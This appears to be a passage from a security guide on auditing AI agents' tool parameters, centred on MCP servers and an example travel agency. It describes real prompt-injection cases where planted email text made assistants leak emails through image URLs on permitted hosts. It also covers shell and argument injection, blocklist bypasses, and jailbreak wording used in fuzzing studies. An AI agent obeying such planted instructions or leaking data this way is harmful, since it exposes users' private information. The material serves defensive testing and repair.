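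Blocklists of internal addresses are easy to get wrong. The MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, blocked requests to private addresses when it verified a publisher's domain. According to OSV, the registry's blocklist missed several IPv6 ranges that can contain an IPv4 address, including an internal one. Version 1.7.7 fixes this. A tool that doesn't need IPv6 can avoid the problem by using only IPv4, as the example does.

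Many web libraries follow redirects automatically, so a developer has to turn this off to make the fourth check possible. Bishop Fox describes such a flaw in OpenClaw, an agent whose plugin downloader followed redirects to internal systems. The handler should also attach passwords and access tokens only to requests for the hosts that need them, because a redirect could otherwise send them to someone else.

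A team can run the code that fetches URLs in a container with no route to internal services. An attacker who exploits a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in the handler then gains little, because connections to those services fail whatever the URL contains.

### Permitted hosts that pass data on

A request can pass all five checks and still leak data, because a permitted host may store what it receives or send it elsewhere. A team could remove webhook.site from its allowlist, but many ordinary sites also accept data from strangers.

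Superhuman, an email application, let its AI assistant's answers include images from docs.google.com. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, explains that the same host serves Google Forms, which saves answers supplied in a URL. PromptArmor showed that an instruction in one email could make the assistant put the contents of other emails into the URL of an attacker's form and present that URL as an image. When the application requested the image, it submitted the form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. The URL was part of the model's answer, so an auditor who looked only at tool calls would have missed it.

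A permitted host can also make a second request itself. Varonis found that Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed images from a Bing address that would fetch another URL on request, so data sent to Bing could reach an attacker. Checking redirects wouldn't have helped, because Bing's own server made the second request. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

OpenAI considers lists of trusted sites too weak for these reasons, and too restrictive for people who browse widely, so it checks the exact URL instead. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records the public URLs it finds. An agent may automatically load any URL the crawler has already recorded. A URL that the model has just built around a customer's data won't be in that record, so OpenAI's system directs the agent to try another site or warns the user.

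An attacker who sees which of several indexed pages an agent opens still learns something from that choice, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. One choice among 1,000 pages reveals about 10 bits, or roughly two letters, so this leaks data far more slowly than writing a whole email into a query string. The article suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to load the same URL twice in a session.

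It also warns that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the rule and apply it. In April 2026, three months after OpenAI described the rule, PromptArmor reported that the company's Codex agent leaked emails through an image that led to a Google Form. A new URL containing a victim's emails was very unlikely to be in a public index, so Codex probably wasn't applying the rule to those images. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

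### Two kinds of command injection

Handlers often run other programs, and they can do so in two ways:

```python
# A shell parses the whole line, including the value
subprocess.run(f"{CONVERTER} {BOOKINGS_FILE} {target} {format}", shell=True)

# No shell, but the converter still parses each argument
subprocess.run([CONVERTER, BOOKINGS_FILE, target, format])
```

A shell is a program that reads a line of text and runs the commands in it. Spaces separate arguments, and certain characters end one command and begin another. In shell injection, a hostile value contains such characters, and the shell runs part of the value as a new command.

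The second version starts the converter directly and passes each value as a separate argument, so those characters have no special effect. But most programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option. In argument injection, an attacker supplies such a value to turn on an option the developer did not intend.

| | Shell injection | Argument injection |
|---|---|---|
| What misreads the value | The shell | The program the handler started |
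| What an attacker can do | Run any command available to the handler's account | Use any option the program supports |
| Does removing the shell fix it? | Yes | No |

Sun and colleagues found a shell injection flaw in bytebot, where a file-writing tool pasted its `path` into a shell command. They used a hostile path to gain full control of the container in which the agent ran. Nothing in the tool's description suggests that it uses a shell, so an auditor would learn this only from the code. The handler could have avoided the flaw by writing the file with the programming language's own file functions instead of a shell command.

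Anthropic's Git server had an argument injection vulnerability, CVE-2025-68144, as well as its path flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) explains that the tools for comparing versions and switching between them passed the model's values directly to Git. These values were supposed to be version names, but if one was written like a command-line option, Git treated it as an option. One such option makes the comparison command write its result to a file, so a tool meant only to display changes could overwrite files elsewhere on the disk.

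The repaired server rejects values that begin with a dash, then checks that the value names a version in the repository. GitLab lists 2025.12.18 as the first fixed version. MITRE's official record classifies the flaw as CWE-88, while Sun and colleagues' scanner looks for CWE-78, the category for shell commands. An auditor should check whether a scanner covers both.

### A safe way to run a program

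If a handler has to run another program, it should start that program without a shell, fix every argument it can and leave as little as possible to the model. For a tool that counts the lines in a file, the code could be:

```python
if name.startswith("-"):
    raise ValueError("Value looks like an option")
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", name])
```

The developer chose the program and its one option. The bare `--` marks the end of the options, so the program treats everything after it as ordinary values. The test on the first line is a second safeguard, and the main one for programs that don't support `--`. This code guards only against injection, so `name` still needs the checks that apply to any file path.

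The marker's meaning varies by program, so the auditor should read the manual. Git, for instance, uses the two dashes to separate versions from file names, so they don't stop a version name from being read as an option. A rule against leading dashes wouldn't reject any valid branch name, because Git doesn't allow branch names to start with a dash. If file names may legitimately start with a dash, the handler can put the full folder path in front of them, as `save_export` does with `target`.

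A fixed list of arguments also fails if the program runs commands it receives as arguments. Shells do this, and so do some ordinary tools for finding files or connecting to other machines. On Windows, launching a batch file starts the system's command interpreter even when the developer didn't ask for a shell.

### A blocklist of dangerous commands

Some agents have a tool that accepts an entire shell command, so the parameter is itself code. MS-Agent, an agent framework from ModelScope, tried to make such a tool safe with a method called `check_safe()`, which rejected any command that matched one of a list of regular expressions (patterns that describe text).

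CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports that attackers could get past the default list and run any command with the agent's privileges (CVE-2026-2256). Hostile text in a document the agent was asked to summarise could be enough. Adding patterns to the list is unlikely to fix the weakness easily, because the same shell command can be written in many ways. The shell also removes quotation marks and fills in variables after the filter has finished, so the filter checks different text from what runs.

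ModelScope had provided no patch or statement by March 2, 2026, more than six weeks after the center notified it. The center advises using MS-Agent only with trusted or sanitised content, replacing the blocklist with a strict allowlist, and isolating the tool in a sandbox with few privileges. Limiting the agent to such content would rule out reading customers' email. An allowlist is more practical, but it has to cover arguments as well as program names, because many harmless-looking programs can start others through an option. For most agents, a few tools with fixed commands would be easier to secure.

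### Repairing `url` and `format`

The travel agency replaces free choice of host with a list of the hotels and airlines it works with:

```python
HOSTS = {
    "www.hotel-azul.example",
    "www.pension-mar.example",
    "www.north-air.example",
}
```

The handler uses this list in `check` and also rejects any URL with a query string. The agency leaves out link shorteners, form services and other sites that store or forward strangers' data. It runs the fetching code in a container that can connect only to the listed sites.

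The container removes the point for privilege, so the total for `url` falls from 4 to 3. The parameter's effect score stays at 1 because a model could still write private data into the path, where a dishonest hotel could read it. The agency could remove most of that risk by storing the exact URL of each hotel's contact and opening-hours pages and letting the model choose one by name. Someone would then have to update the list whenever a hotel reorganised its site.

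Employees lose some convenience because the agent can no longer open links to unfamiliar guesthouses or read pages that need dates in the query string. The agency can log the rejected hosts and allow the ones employees often need. To let the agent look up room prices, a developer can give the tool a date parameter and have the handler build the query string.

For `format`, the agency enforces a fixed choice in the handler and adds the spreadsheet format that staff have been asking for:

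```python
FORMATS = ("csv", "pdf", "xlsx")

@tool
def save_export(format):
    if format not in FORMATS:
        raise ValueError("Unsupported format")
    # the rest of the handler stays the same
```

None of the three values begins with a dash, so the converter can't parse one as an option. The parameter's grade falls from expression to fixed choice, and its total falls from 6 to 1. If staff later want to choose a page size for PDFs, the developer can add a second parameter with its own short list.

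## Testing the parameters

The repairs to the travel desk's tools look sound in the code. The link check in Anthropic's filesystem server also looked sound, but its error handling cancelled the result. An auditor therefore has to run the software to find out what it does with a hostile value, and can do this in two ways.

A direct test sends the value straight to the handler, without a model, and shows whether the code is safe. An agent-driven test gives the whole agent an ordinary task, with hostile text somewhere in the material it reads, and shows whether an outsider can get the value into a tool call. The auditor needs both results to decide what to do:

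| Direct test | Agent-driven test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The value does harm | The value arrives | An outsider can exploit the flaw now, so the team should repair the handler or switch off the tool at once |
| The value does harm | The value doesn't arrive | The handler still needs repair, because only the model's behaviour is preventing an attack |
| The value does no harm | The value arrives | The handler copes with this value, but attackers can reach it and may try others |
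| The value does no harm | The value doesn't arrive | The auditor has found nothing with these particular values and texts |

The direct test should come first because it is much faster. Ananto and colleagues made a median of more than 40 calls a second in their tests of MCP servers. The agent-driven phase of VIPER-MCP took Sun and colleagues an average of more than 13 minutes per server.

### Calling the handler directly

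ZAP (2026), the project behind an open-source web-security scanner, describes an add-on that automates the start of a direct test. The add-on connects to an MCP server, lists its tools, resources and prompts, and sends one realistic request to each. The scanner can then attack those requests with its usual rules or vary their parameters. Because the add-on includes resources, the test would also cover table names in resource addresses, where mysql-mcp-server had its SQL injection flaw.

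General scanning rules can detect a database error in a response, but they can't determine which customer owns a booking. The auditor has to add tests for ownership and similar rules by hand.

The list of tools a user receives may also be incomplete. PortSwigger warns that a server might hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it, so the auditor should log in as each kind of user and call every tool in the inventory, including the ones that user can't see.

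For a tool that isn't on an MCP server, a short script can pass the arguments to the part of the orchestrator that starts handlers. This is better than calling the handler directly, because the test then includes any validation that normally runs before the handler.

### When the model spoils the attack

An agent-driven attack that fails doesn't show that the handler is safe, because the model may have changed the hostile value before sending it. Sun and colleagues saw this in context-sync, a server with a tool for Git operations. Its handler put a path between quotation marks in a shell command without sanitizing it. In the first round of testing, the model called the right tool but supplied an ordinary path. By the third round, the test prompt contained a value that would have broken out of the quotation marks, but the model made it harmless by escaping the special characters.

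The researchers noticed this only because they compared the request the server received with the one they had intended. The value arrived intact by the seventh round, and the eighth produced a visible effect. An auditor who stopped after four rounds would have recorded four failed attempts, even though the handler had no defence. In lanhu-mcp, the model replaced a hostile value with a number, but a reworded attempt reached the file system one round later.

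Sometimes the model never sends a hostile value. VIPER-MCP's static phase found a route to a network request in the directus-mcp server, but its agent called the tool with a harmless public address and so didn't confirm a vulnerability. Ananto and colleagues sent hostile addresses directly to the same server and found an SSRF flaw.

A test can also miss a flaw because of the model that writes its prompts. Sun and colleagues tried five models in that role and five as the agent under test, on 130 servers known to be vulnerable. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring the prompts, the system triggered flaws on 83 to 88 servers, depending on the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, it triggered flaws on two at most, because the model refused to write such prompts. Before relying on a clean result, an auditor should check that the same test system can trigger a known flaw in a handler.

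### How ToFu recognises a violation

Both kinds of test need a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether a violation has happened. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, traditionally checks for crashes. This misses most flaws in an agent's tools. For example, a tool that reads a file outside its permitted folder usually returns the contents and reports success.

Ananto and colleagues base ToFu's oracles on each parameter's documented meaning. One of the tools they tested takes a screenshot of a web page. Its schema says only that `url` is a string, but the description calls it the URL of a webpage. ToFu tests such a tool in five steps:

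1. It reads the tool's name, description and parameter schema.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, selects suitable checks from a fixed collection of 74. For some checks it also states what the tool should do with a hostile value, which may be to return an error, return a harmless result such as an empty list, or accept the value. For the screenshot tool, the model selected eight checks and required an error in every case.
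3. The model writes about 11 starting inputs per tool, using a library of hostile values. The screenshot tool's inputs included internal addresses and the address of a local file.
4. A fuzzer called Atheris varies the values but keeps each call valid under the schema, so the server doesn't reject it before the handler runs. It keeps the variants that reach new parts of the code.
5. The selected checks examine each call and report violations.

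The screenshot tool accepted a `file` address, returned a picture of the file and reported success. The researchers repeated the call by hand to confirm the flaw. When given a folder's address, the tool also returned a picture of the folder's contents.

The language model has no part in the last step. It only connects parameters to checks that the researchers wrote in advance. They describe a check as S = ⟨A, G, O, I⟩, where A is the kind of parameter it applies to, G is the hostile inputs, O is the security property, and I is what ToFu must observe. For example, the path traversal check applies to parameters that hold paths (A). Its hostile inputs include absolute paths and paths that lead to a parent folder (G). It requires every opened file to be inside the root (O), so ToFu must observe the list of files the tool opened (I).

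ToFu collects that evidence in two ways. In Python servers, 21 tracers record sensitive operations, such as opening a file, starting a process or connecting to a network address. The checks then examine what the handler did, even if the call returned an error. Most of the tracers' checks have no equivalent for JavaScript servers, so ToFu usually relies on the outcome there. It reports a violation if

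V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E)

This means that the value x breaks the rule and the tool T did not reject it, taking into account any side effects E that ToFu observed. A report of success alone is weaker evidence, because the tool may have ignored the bad value. In a separate experiment, removing the tracers reduced the number of suspected flaws in Python servers from 169 to 107.

### What ToFu found

ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs on 147 of the 273 servers. In 326 cases, it had directly observed a dangerous operation or an unescaped hostile value. It flagged the other 182 because a tool reported success when it should have rejected the input. The researchers reviewed all 508 by hand, dismissed 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 verified bugs, which affected 343 tools on 118 servers, or 43% of those tested.

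| Type of bug | Number | What the tool did |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returned part of its input without escaping it |
| Path traversal | 64 | Used a file outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Let a value add false lines to a log |
| SSRF | 7 | Contacted a forbidden address |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Read sensitive data and sent it out |
| Command injection | 3 | Let a value start another command |
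| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Left a file behind after the call |

About two thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection, and their severity depends on how the text is used afterwards. Reflected output can run a script if a browser displays it as part of a page, but does little if only a model reads it. The 79 path, network, exfiltration and command bugs are more serious as a group.

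None of the 253 is an SQL injection, although ToFu checks for it. This is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because the check works only inside Python servers and many database tools can't run without a database. A scan of the wider collection of 1,404 repositories found code that executes SQL in about 20% of the Python projects and 15% of the JavaScript ones. The Apache Doris flaw described in Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* is a confirmed SQL injection. ToFu's 273 servers included mysql-mcp-server, but ToFu tests only tools, so it would not have tried the resource address where that server's flaw was.

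ToFu also left many tools untested. Of the 482 servers the researchers could install, it executed a tool on 417, and at least one call succeeded on 273. Many of the others needed a login or an outside service. Even on the 273 servers, ToFu executed only 1,507 of the 3,405 tools in its first complete run. The researchers found and verified bugs on 118 of these servers, but the other 155 are not necessarily safe.

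### Checks, time and chance

The researchers removed parts of ToFu one at a time to see which ones mattered. They did not review these results by hand, so the figures are candidates:

| Version of ToFu | Path traversal | SSRF | Command injection | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, first run | 100 | 38 | 4 | 436 |
| The model writes no starting inputs | 91 | 43 | 2 | 396 |
| The model selects no checks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 311 |
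| No model at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 293 |
| No starting inputs | 1 | 42 | 2 | 244 |

When the model selected no checks, ToFu kept only the 11 that always run, and it no longer reported any path traversal. The starting inputs were the same, so the tools were still receiving hostile paths, but none of the remaining checks identified the results as violations. A test suite can therefore send well-chosen hostile values and still report nothing because its checks don't match the parameters.

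Running all 74 checks on every tool more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of those on newly flagged tools were false. It also revealed 13 real bugs that the complete version had missed. Five were in one WordPress server written in JavaScript, for which the model had selected a network check that works only in Python. Auditors who choose checks by hand can make the same mistake, so they should confirm that each check can detect a violation in the software they are testing.

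ToFu tested each tool for 60 seconds and found 231 of the 253 bugs. It found the other 22 in 24-hour tests of 34 servers, between 111 seconds and 70 minutes after it began testing a tool. The remaining 239 servers did not get the longer test and may contain more bugs that take longer than 60 seconds to find.

Three complete fuzzer runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Any two runs shared 75% to 81% of their combined candidates. An auditor should therefore run a fuzzer several times and merge the results. Replaying the exact input that exposed a flaw is a better way to test a repair, because a new run might miss the flaw by chance.

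### Confirming flaws through an agent

To confirm a route found in VIPER-MCP's static phase, Sun and colleagues first modify the server to record every call to the suspected sink. A language model then writes four versions of a request meant to make the agent call the vulnerable tool with a hostile value.

After each attempt, another model gives two scores out of ten, one for how close the agent came to calling the right tool and one for how far the value got towards the sink. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the system rewrites the request. If the agent chose the right tool but the value didn't reach the sink, the system changes the value. Changing the request and the value separately prevents a correction to one from spoiling the other. When the researchers chose the next prompt at random instead of by score, they could exploit only 77 vulnerable servers, down from 120.

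Sun and colleagues ran the system on 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by publication. They counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the hostile value reached the sink, and the call had an observable effect. Meeting these conditions is strong evidence that the 106 flaws are real, but it doesn't show how many others the repositories contain.

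The researchers also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners, on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them:

| Scanner | False alarms on 130 safe servers | Missed on 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers itself. The ten servers it missed had types of flaw that it doesn't look for, so they must all be among the other 63. It therefore missed about 16% of those 63, which is still far better than the other two scanners did on the full set.

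In the comparison by Ananto and colleagues, VIPER-MCP confirmed far fewer bugs than ToFu had found on the same 273 servers. Its static phase flagged 48 servers, and its agent confirmed one exploit on each of 11. ToFu had also flagged seven of those 11, and the other four involved tools meant to run code. ToFu's total of 253 bugs includes types that VIPER-MCP ignores, so it is fairer to compare the 11 exploits with ToFu's 74 path, network and command bugs. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from VIPER-MCP's extra requirement that a model deliver the value within ten rounds.

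Sun and colleagues gave their prompts to the agent as requests, so an exploit confirmed this way shows the travel desk only what a user can make its agent do. Someone who can only email the agency has to influence the agent through text it reads while working for somebody else, and the auditor must test that separately.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, applied a similar method to 20 popular open-source agents. Their system, AgentFuzz, spent up to five minutes on each of 828 places where the code called a sink, and found 34 flaws, including SQL injection. It used harmless test values, such as an instruction to print a number. When Liu and colleagues switched to harmful values, they could exploit 14 of the 34 flaws only after adding wording to overcome the model's restrictions. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, so that number would probably be different today. Harmless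 values are still the right choice for an audit because they avoid damage and make a model's refusal less likely to hide a flaw.

### Why scanners disagree

Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with five other ways of analysing the same 273 servers:

| Analyser | What it reports | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Hostile values that a running tool mishandles | 118 | – |
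| Claude Sonnet 5 | Problems found in a review of each tool | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | Suspicious patterns in source code | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | Errors when an agent uses a tool | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, static phase | Routes from a parameter to a sink | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | Risky descriptions, and code that doesn't match them | 46 | 23 |

The table can't be used to rank the analysers, because they look for different things and the researchers verified only ToFu's findings by hand. CodeQL produced 59 alerts on a Google Workspace server where ToFu found nothing, but ToFu ran without a Google account, so only one of the server's tools succeeded. CodeQL doesn't need to run a server, but many of its alerts concerned matters such as what the program writes to its logs, which an attacker may be unable to influence through a tool.

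ToFu did not flag 88 servers that at least one of the other five analysers flagged. About 63% of these servers failed to start, froze or rejected every input before their main code ran. Others had problems, such as file races, that ToFu is poorly suited to finding. ToFu was the only analyser to flag eight servers.

Larger studies also find that scanner alerts are unreliable. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers, more than half of them runnable. Existing scanners classified 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts checked were correct, and the scanners were inconsistent with one another. The high percentage may therefore reflect scanner error more than actual risk.

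How often a scanner's alerts are correct depends heavily on the type of alert. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one person checked 294 findings from the study's own scanner and judged 56% of them correct. Between 79% and 93% were correct for problems that a scanner can detect from a short piece of text, such as a dependency with no fixed version. Only 17% to 24% were correct for problems that depend on how the program later uses a value, such as whether a string reaches a shell. Most of the flaws that a parameter audit looks for are of this second type.

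Scanners of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent, agree even less. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners together flagged 24,148 skills in a public registry, but all three flagged only 446 of them. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a single scanner was responsible for 81.9% of the flagged skills. Skills differ from MCP servers, so these figures don't apply directly to servers. They are still another reason to treat an alert as a suggestion of what to test, and to keep testing tools that have no alerts.

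### A test plan for the travel desk

The travel agency should test a copy of its agent in a container or virtual machine with no route to the internet or the company's own systems. Fuzzing can damage the machine it runs on. During Ananto and colleagues' tests, one server followed a hostile path outside its folder, and another started new processes without limit. The copy should contain invented customers and passwords that work nowhere else.

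The auditor then adds markers, which are files and records containing random text that could not appear anywhere by chance. If a marker turns up in a result, the auditor knows exactly where it came from. The travel desk needs these:

- customers A and B in the north office and customer C in the south office, each with a booking, a note and an attachment that contain different markers
- a marker file outside the attachments folder
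- a stand-in hotel website, with one page that redirects to an internal address
- a stand-in internal service that records every connection

The stand-in hotel needs an address that looks public, because the repaired handler rejects internal addresses. The auditor logs the files the handlers open, the programs they start and the queries they send.

After the repairs, the agent has ten parameters. In the tests, an employee of the north office is logged in and has customer A's record open:

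| Parameter | Safe value | Hostile class | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_bookings.text` | A city | Search operators and wildcards | Customer C's marker appears |
| `search_bookings.filter` | Next week's departures | Unlisted fields and operators, or special characters in a value | The database runs an unlisted condition, or customer C's marker appears |
| `search_bookings.limit` | 20 | Negative and very large numbers | The tool returns more rows than the agreed maximum |
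| `run_report.report` | A listed report | Unlisted names and SQL text | The database runs any other query, or customer C's marker appears |
| `read_attachment.attachment_id` | Customer A's attachment | Customer B's attachment, or a path | The handler opens any file except customer A's |
| `save_export.format` | CSV | Unlisted formats and command options | The converter starts |
| `read_web_page.url` | A page on the hotel site | Unlisted hosts, internal addresses, redirects and query strings | The server sends a request that the rules forbid |
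| `read_web_page.region` | Headings | A selector written by the tester | The tool returns any text |
| `update_booking.booking_id` | Customer A's booking | Customer B's booking | Customer B's record changes |
| `update_booking.note` | A meal request | Page markup, line breaks and very long text | A staff page runs the markup, a log gains a false line, or the database stores an overlong note |

The test of `limit` will probably fail at first, because none of the repairs so far has set a maximum for it. The auditor should also send the two parameters the agency removed, `customer_id` and the export path, and confirm that the handlers ignore or reject them.

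In code, the test of `booking_id` could look like this:

```python
def test_booking_of_another_customer():
    log_in(EMPLOYEE, open_record=CUSTOMER_A)

    call("update_booking", booking_id=BOOKING_A, note="Window seat")
    assert note_of(BOOKING_A) == "Window seat"       # the tool works

    try:
        call("update_booking", booking_id=BOOKING_B, note="Changed")
    except ToolError:
        pass                                         # an error is fine
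    assert note_of(BOOKING_B) == MARKER_B            # the oracle
```

Without the first call, a broken tool that rejected everything would pass. The test checks customer B's record instead of the error message, since a handler might change the record and then return an error.

Before the first test, the auditor deliberately triggers each oracle, for instance by opening the marker file from the service account and checking that the log records it. The auditor also runs the tests against the old versions of the handlers, where the tests for known flaws should fail. Between tests, the auditor restores the copy so that a value stored by one test can't affect the next.

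### How many agent trials are enough

The agent-driven tests use the same copy and markers. The auditor picks from the inventory the routes by which a stranger's text can reach the model: an email, an attachment, a hotel's web page and a note saved in an earlier conversation. In each trial, an employee's ordinary request leads the agent to read text with instructions to take a harmless but forbidden action, such as adding a marker to customer B's booking.

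The auditor records the exact arguments of every call and whether the oracle reported a violation. From the arguments, the auditor can tell whether the model ignored the text, altered the value or passed it on intact. The repair worked if the value reached the handler and the handler rejected it.

Suppose the value never arrives in 60 trials, each in a new conversation. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that 60 independent trials all fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

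(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Sixty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of almost 5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 60 emails would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lower limits need many more trials:

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When a model resists most attacks, a small test can easily miss the ones that would succeed. In the results Schneier reproduced, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts. If the travel desk's agent failed at the same rate, 60 trials would have an 89% chance of producing no successful attacks.

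The calculation applies only to the texts, model and settings in the trials. Sixty runs with one email measure how well that email works, and the agency has to repeat them when it changes the model or its instructions. They don't measure the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure. In context-sync, the first prompt might have failed 60 times in a row, but a revised one delivered the hostile value by the seventh round.

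An auditor can imitate such an attacker by rewriting the planted text after every failure. The trials are no longer independent, so the formula doesn't apply, and a clean result depends heavily on the auditor's skill and patience. Auditors should therefore use the direct test to decide whether a handler needs repair, and can use the agent-driven test to help decide how urgent the repair is.

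## Restricting and monitoring the parameters

The travel desk's repairs so far each dealt with one kind of value, such as SQL or a file path. Seven general restrictions apply to any parameter. The table puts the ones that take most away from an attacker first:

| Restriction | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool or parameter | Every hostile value | The agent can't do that job | An upgrade or plugin adds it back |
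| Have the server supply the value | Every hostile value from the model | The agent can't act on anything outside the session | The session holds the wrong person or record, or a call can override it |
| Offer a fixed choice or a reference number | Values that nobody listed | Developers have to foresee what users need | The list includes a dangerous option, or nobody checks who owns the numbered item |
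| Constrain type, range and pattern in the schema | Malformed values from the model | Some unusual but valid requests fail | The provider ignores the constraint, or a caller bypasses the model |
| Validate in the handler | Values that break a written rule, whoever sends them | Code and tests for each parameter | The rule misses one form of a hostile value |
| Apply a policy to each call | Valid values that don't fit the current task | Blocked work, and rules to maintain | The task needs the same tool that the attacker wants |
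| Limit the process with privileges and a sandbox | Damage outside the permitted area | Separate accounts and containers to run | The process misuses what it may legitimately reach |

Developers rarely use the first or the last of these. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 flaws in MCP servers and examined the repairs for 41 of them. Developers rewrote the code more safely in 19 cases, sanitised the input in 17, removed the feature in three and isolated it in two. The average repair changed about 204 lines in three files, and four of the 41 flaws were still exploitable after repair. Deleting a parameter is often a smaller change, and it leaves no check for an attacker to get around.

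### Values the model never sets

An application can offer a tool only some of the time. The travel desk could offer `update_booking` only while an employee has a customer's record open, so that an agent summarising hotel pages can't change a booking. The orchestrator must also refuse calls to a tool it isn't currently offering, because a model can still write such a call.

If the agent needs a value that the application already has, the server should supply it. Several frameworks support this. In LangChain, a developer can mark an argument as injected. The framework then leaves it out of the schema the model receives, and the application fills it in when the tool runs. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases has authenticated parameters, which take a value such as an email address from the user's verified sign-in token.

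A hidden argument needs the same test call as any other server-supplied value, because a caller may still be able to override it. The session also has to identify the actual user. If every request reaches the handler under one shared login, the reliability of a server-supplied customer number depends entirely on the code that set it.

### Constraints in the schema

A schema constraint is cheap, and it helps an honest model write a correct call. At the travel desk, `limit` still has no maximum. The agency can add one:

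```json
"limit": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 100}
```

Model providers enforce different parts of JSON Schema. Strict modes generally enforce types, required fields and lists of permitted values. Support for numeric ranges, string lengths and patterns varies between providers and changes over time. Some software moves an unsupported constraint into the description, where it guides the model but is not enforced. The auditor should find out whether strict mode is on and check the provider's current documentation for every keyword a tool relies on.

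Sun and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the format of a call but doesn't enforce preconditions or privilege boundaries. The server has to enforce those. Since July 2026, MCP has allowed a wider choice of schema keywords, so a developer can write a rule that covers two parameters. For example, the rule can require a search with an end date to have a start date too, though the server still has to check it.

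### Checks in the handler

The handler repeats the schema's check, because it is the last code to receive the value before the sink:

```python
if type(limit) is not int or not 1 <= limit <= 100:
    raise ValueError("limit must be a whole number from 1 to 100")
```

The Model Context Protocol specification treats an out-of-range value as a tool execution error. The client should pass the error message to the model, which can correct the call and retry. A useful message states the rule the value broke. It should not reveal anything about other records, since an attacker's text may have prompted the call.

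How carefully a developer writes the check makes a large difference. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built a test environment with 12 tools and wrote 33 attack variants that did harm there. The variants included lists of recipients where a check expected one, host names with misleading endings, path traversal, and numbers written as text. The researchers then counted how many variants each type of check would let through:

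| Check | Variants admitted, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools only | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions limited to the current task, with a rule on confidential data | 1 |

The same researchers wrote the attacks and the checks, so other attackers may find variants that neither covers. Still, the simple checks let through more than half of the attacks, and a reviewer could easily have approved those checks after seeing that each argument had one.

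Two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attack episodes. The strictest check admitted 1.3% and 7.7%. In the researchers' wider tests, most of the attacks that still got through were permitted actions with false or misleading content, such as a report in the right place with wrong statements. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further checks on arguments can't reduce this. The travel desk's `note` has the same weakness, because a false note can be the right length and belong to the right booking.

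### Warnings in tool descriptions

Shi, Fu and colleagues also tested a repair that leaves the handler alone and changes only the tool's description. They had found that 7% of 1,856 tool descriptions contained any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, works in three steps:

1. It reads a tool's name, description and schema, and estimates which parameters could reach a sensitive operation and what type of flaw might result.
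2. It rewrites the description to name the risk, the parameters concerned, and the kinds of request that the model should refuse.
3. Before a call runs, it asks the model to reconsider the user's intention, the choice of tool and the arguments.

The researchers wrote 792 malicious requests aimed at 130 tools, based on real flaws, and ran them on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

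| Warning in the description | Without the third step | With the third step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about injection flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the estimated flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general warning and nearly as well as a warning about the right one, so much of the effect probably comes from making the model more cautious with the tool, whatever flaw the warning names. The researchers did not measure how often the model still completed ordinary requests. A model that refused every call would have scored 0%, so the table can't show whether the warnings are usable in practice.

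A warning in a tool's description doesn't make the handler any less vulnerable, and anyone who calls the handler directly won't see it. A model may also ignore the warning, as Llama 3.3 did with the list of URLs in its instructions. Warnings are still worth adding as a temporary measure, especially for a third-party server whose code the team can't change. In Shi, Fu and colleagues' sample, developers who fixed a flaw took an average of 37 days after disclosure, whereas a team can rewrite a description in minutes.

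### Policies on each call

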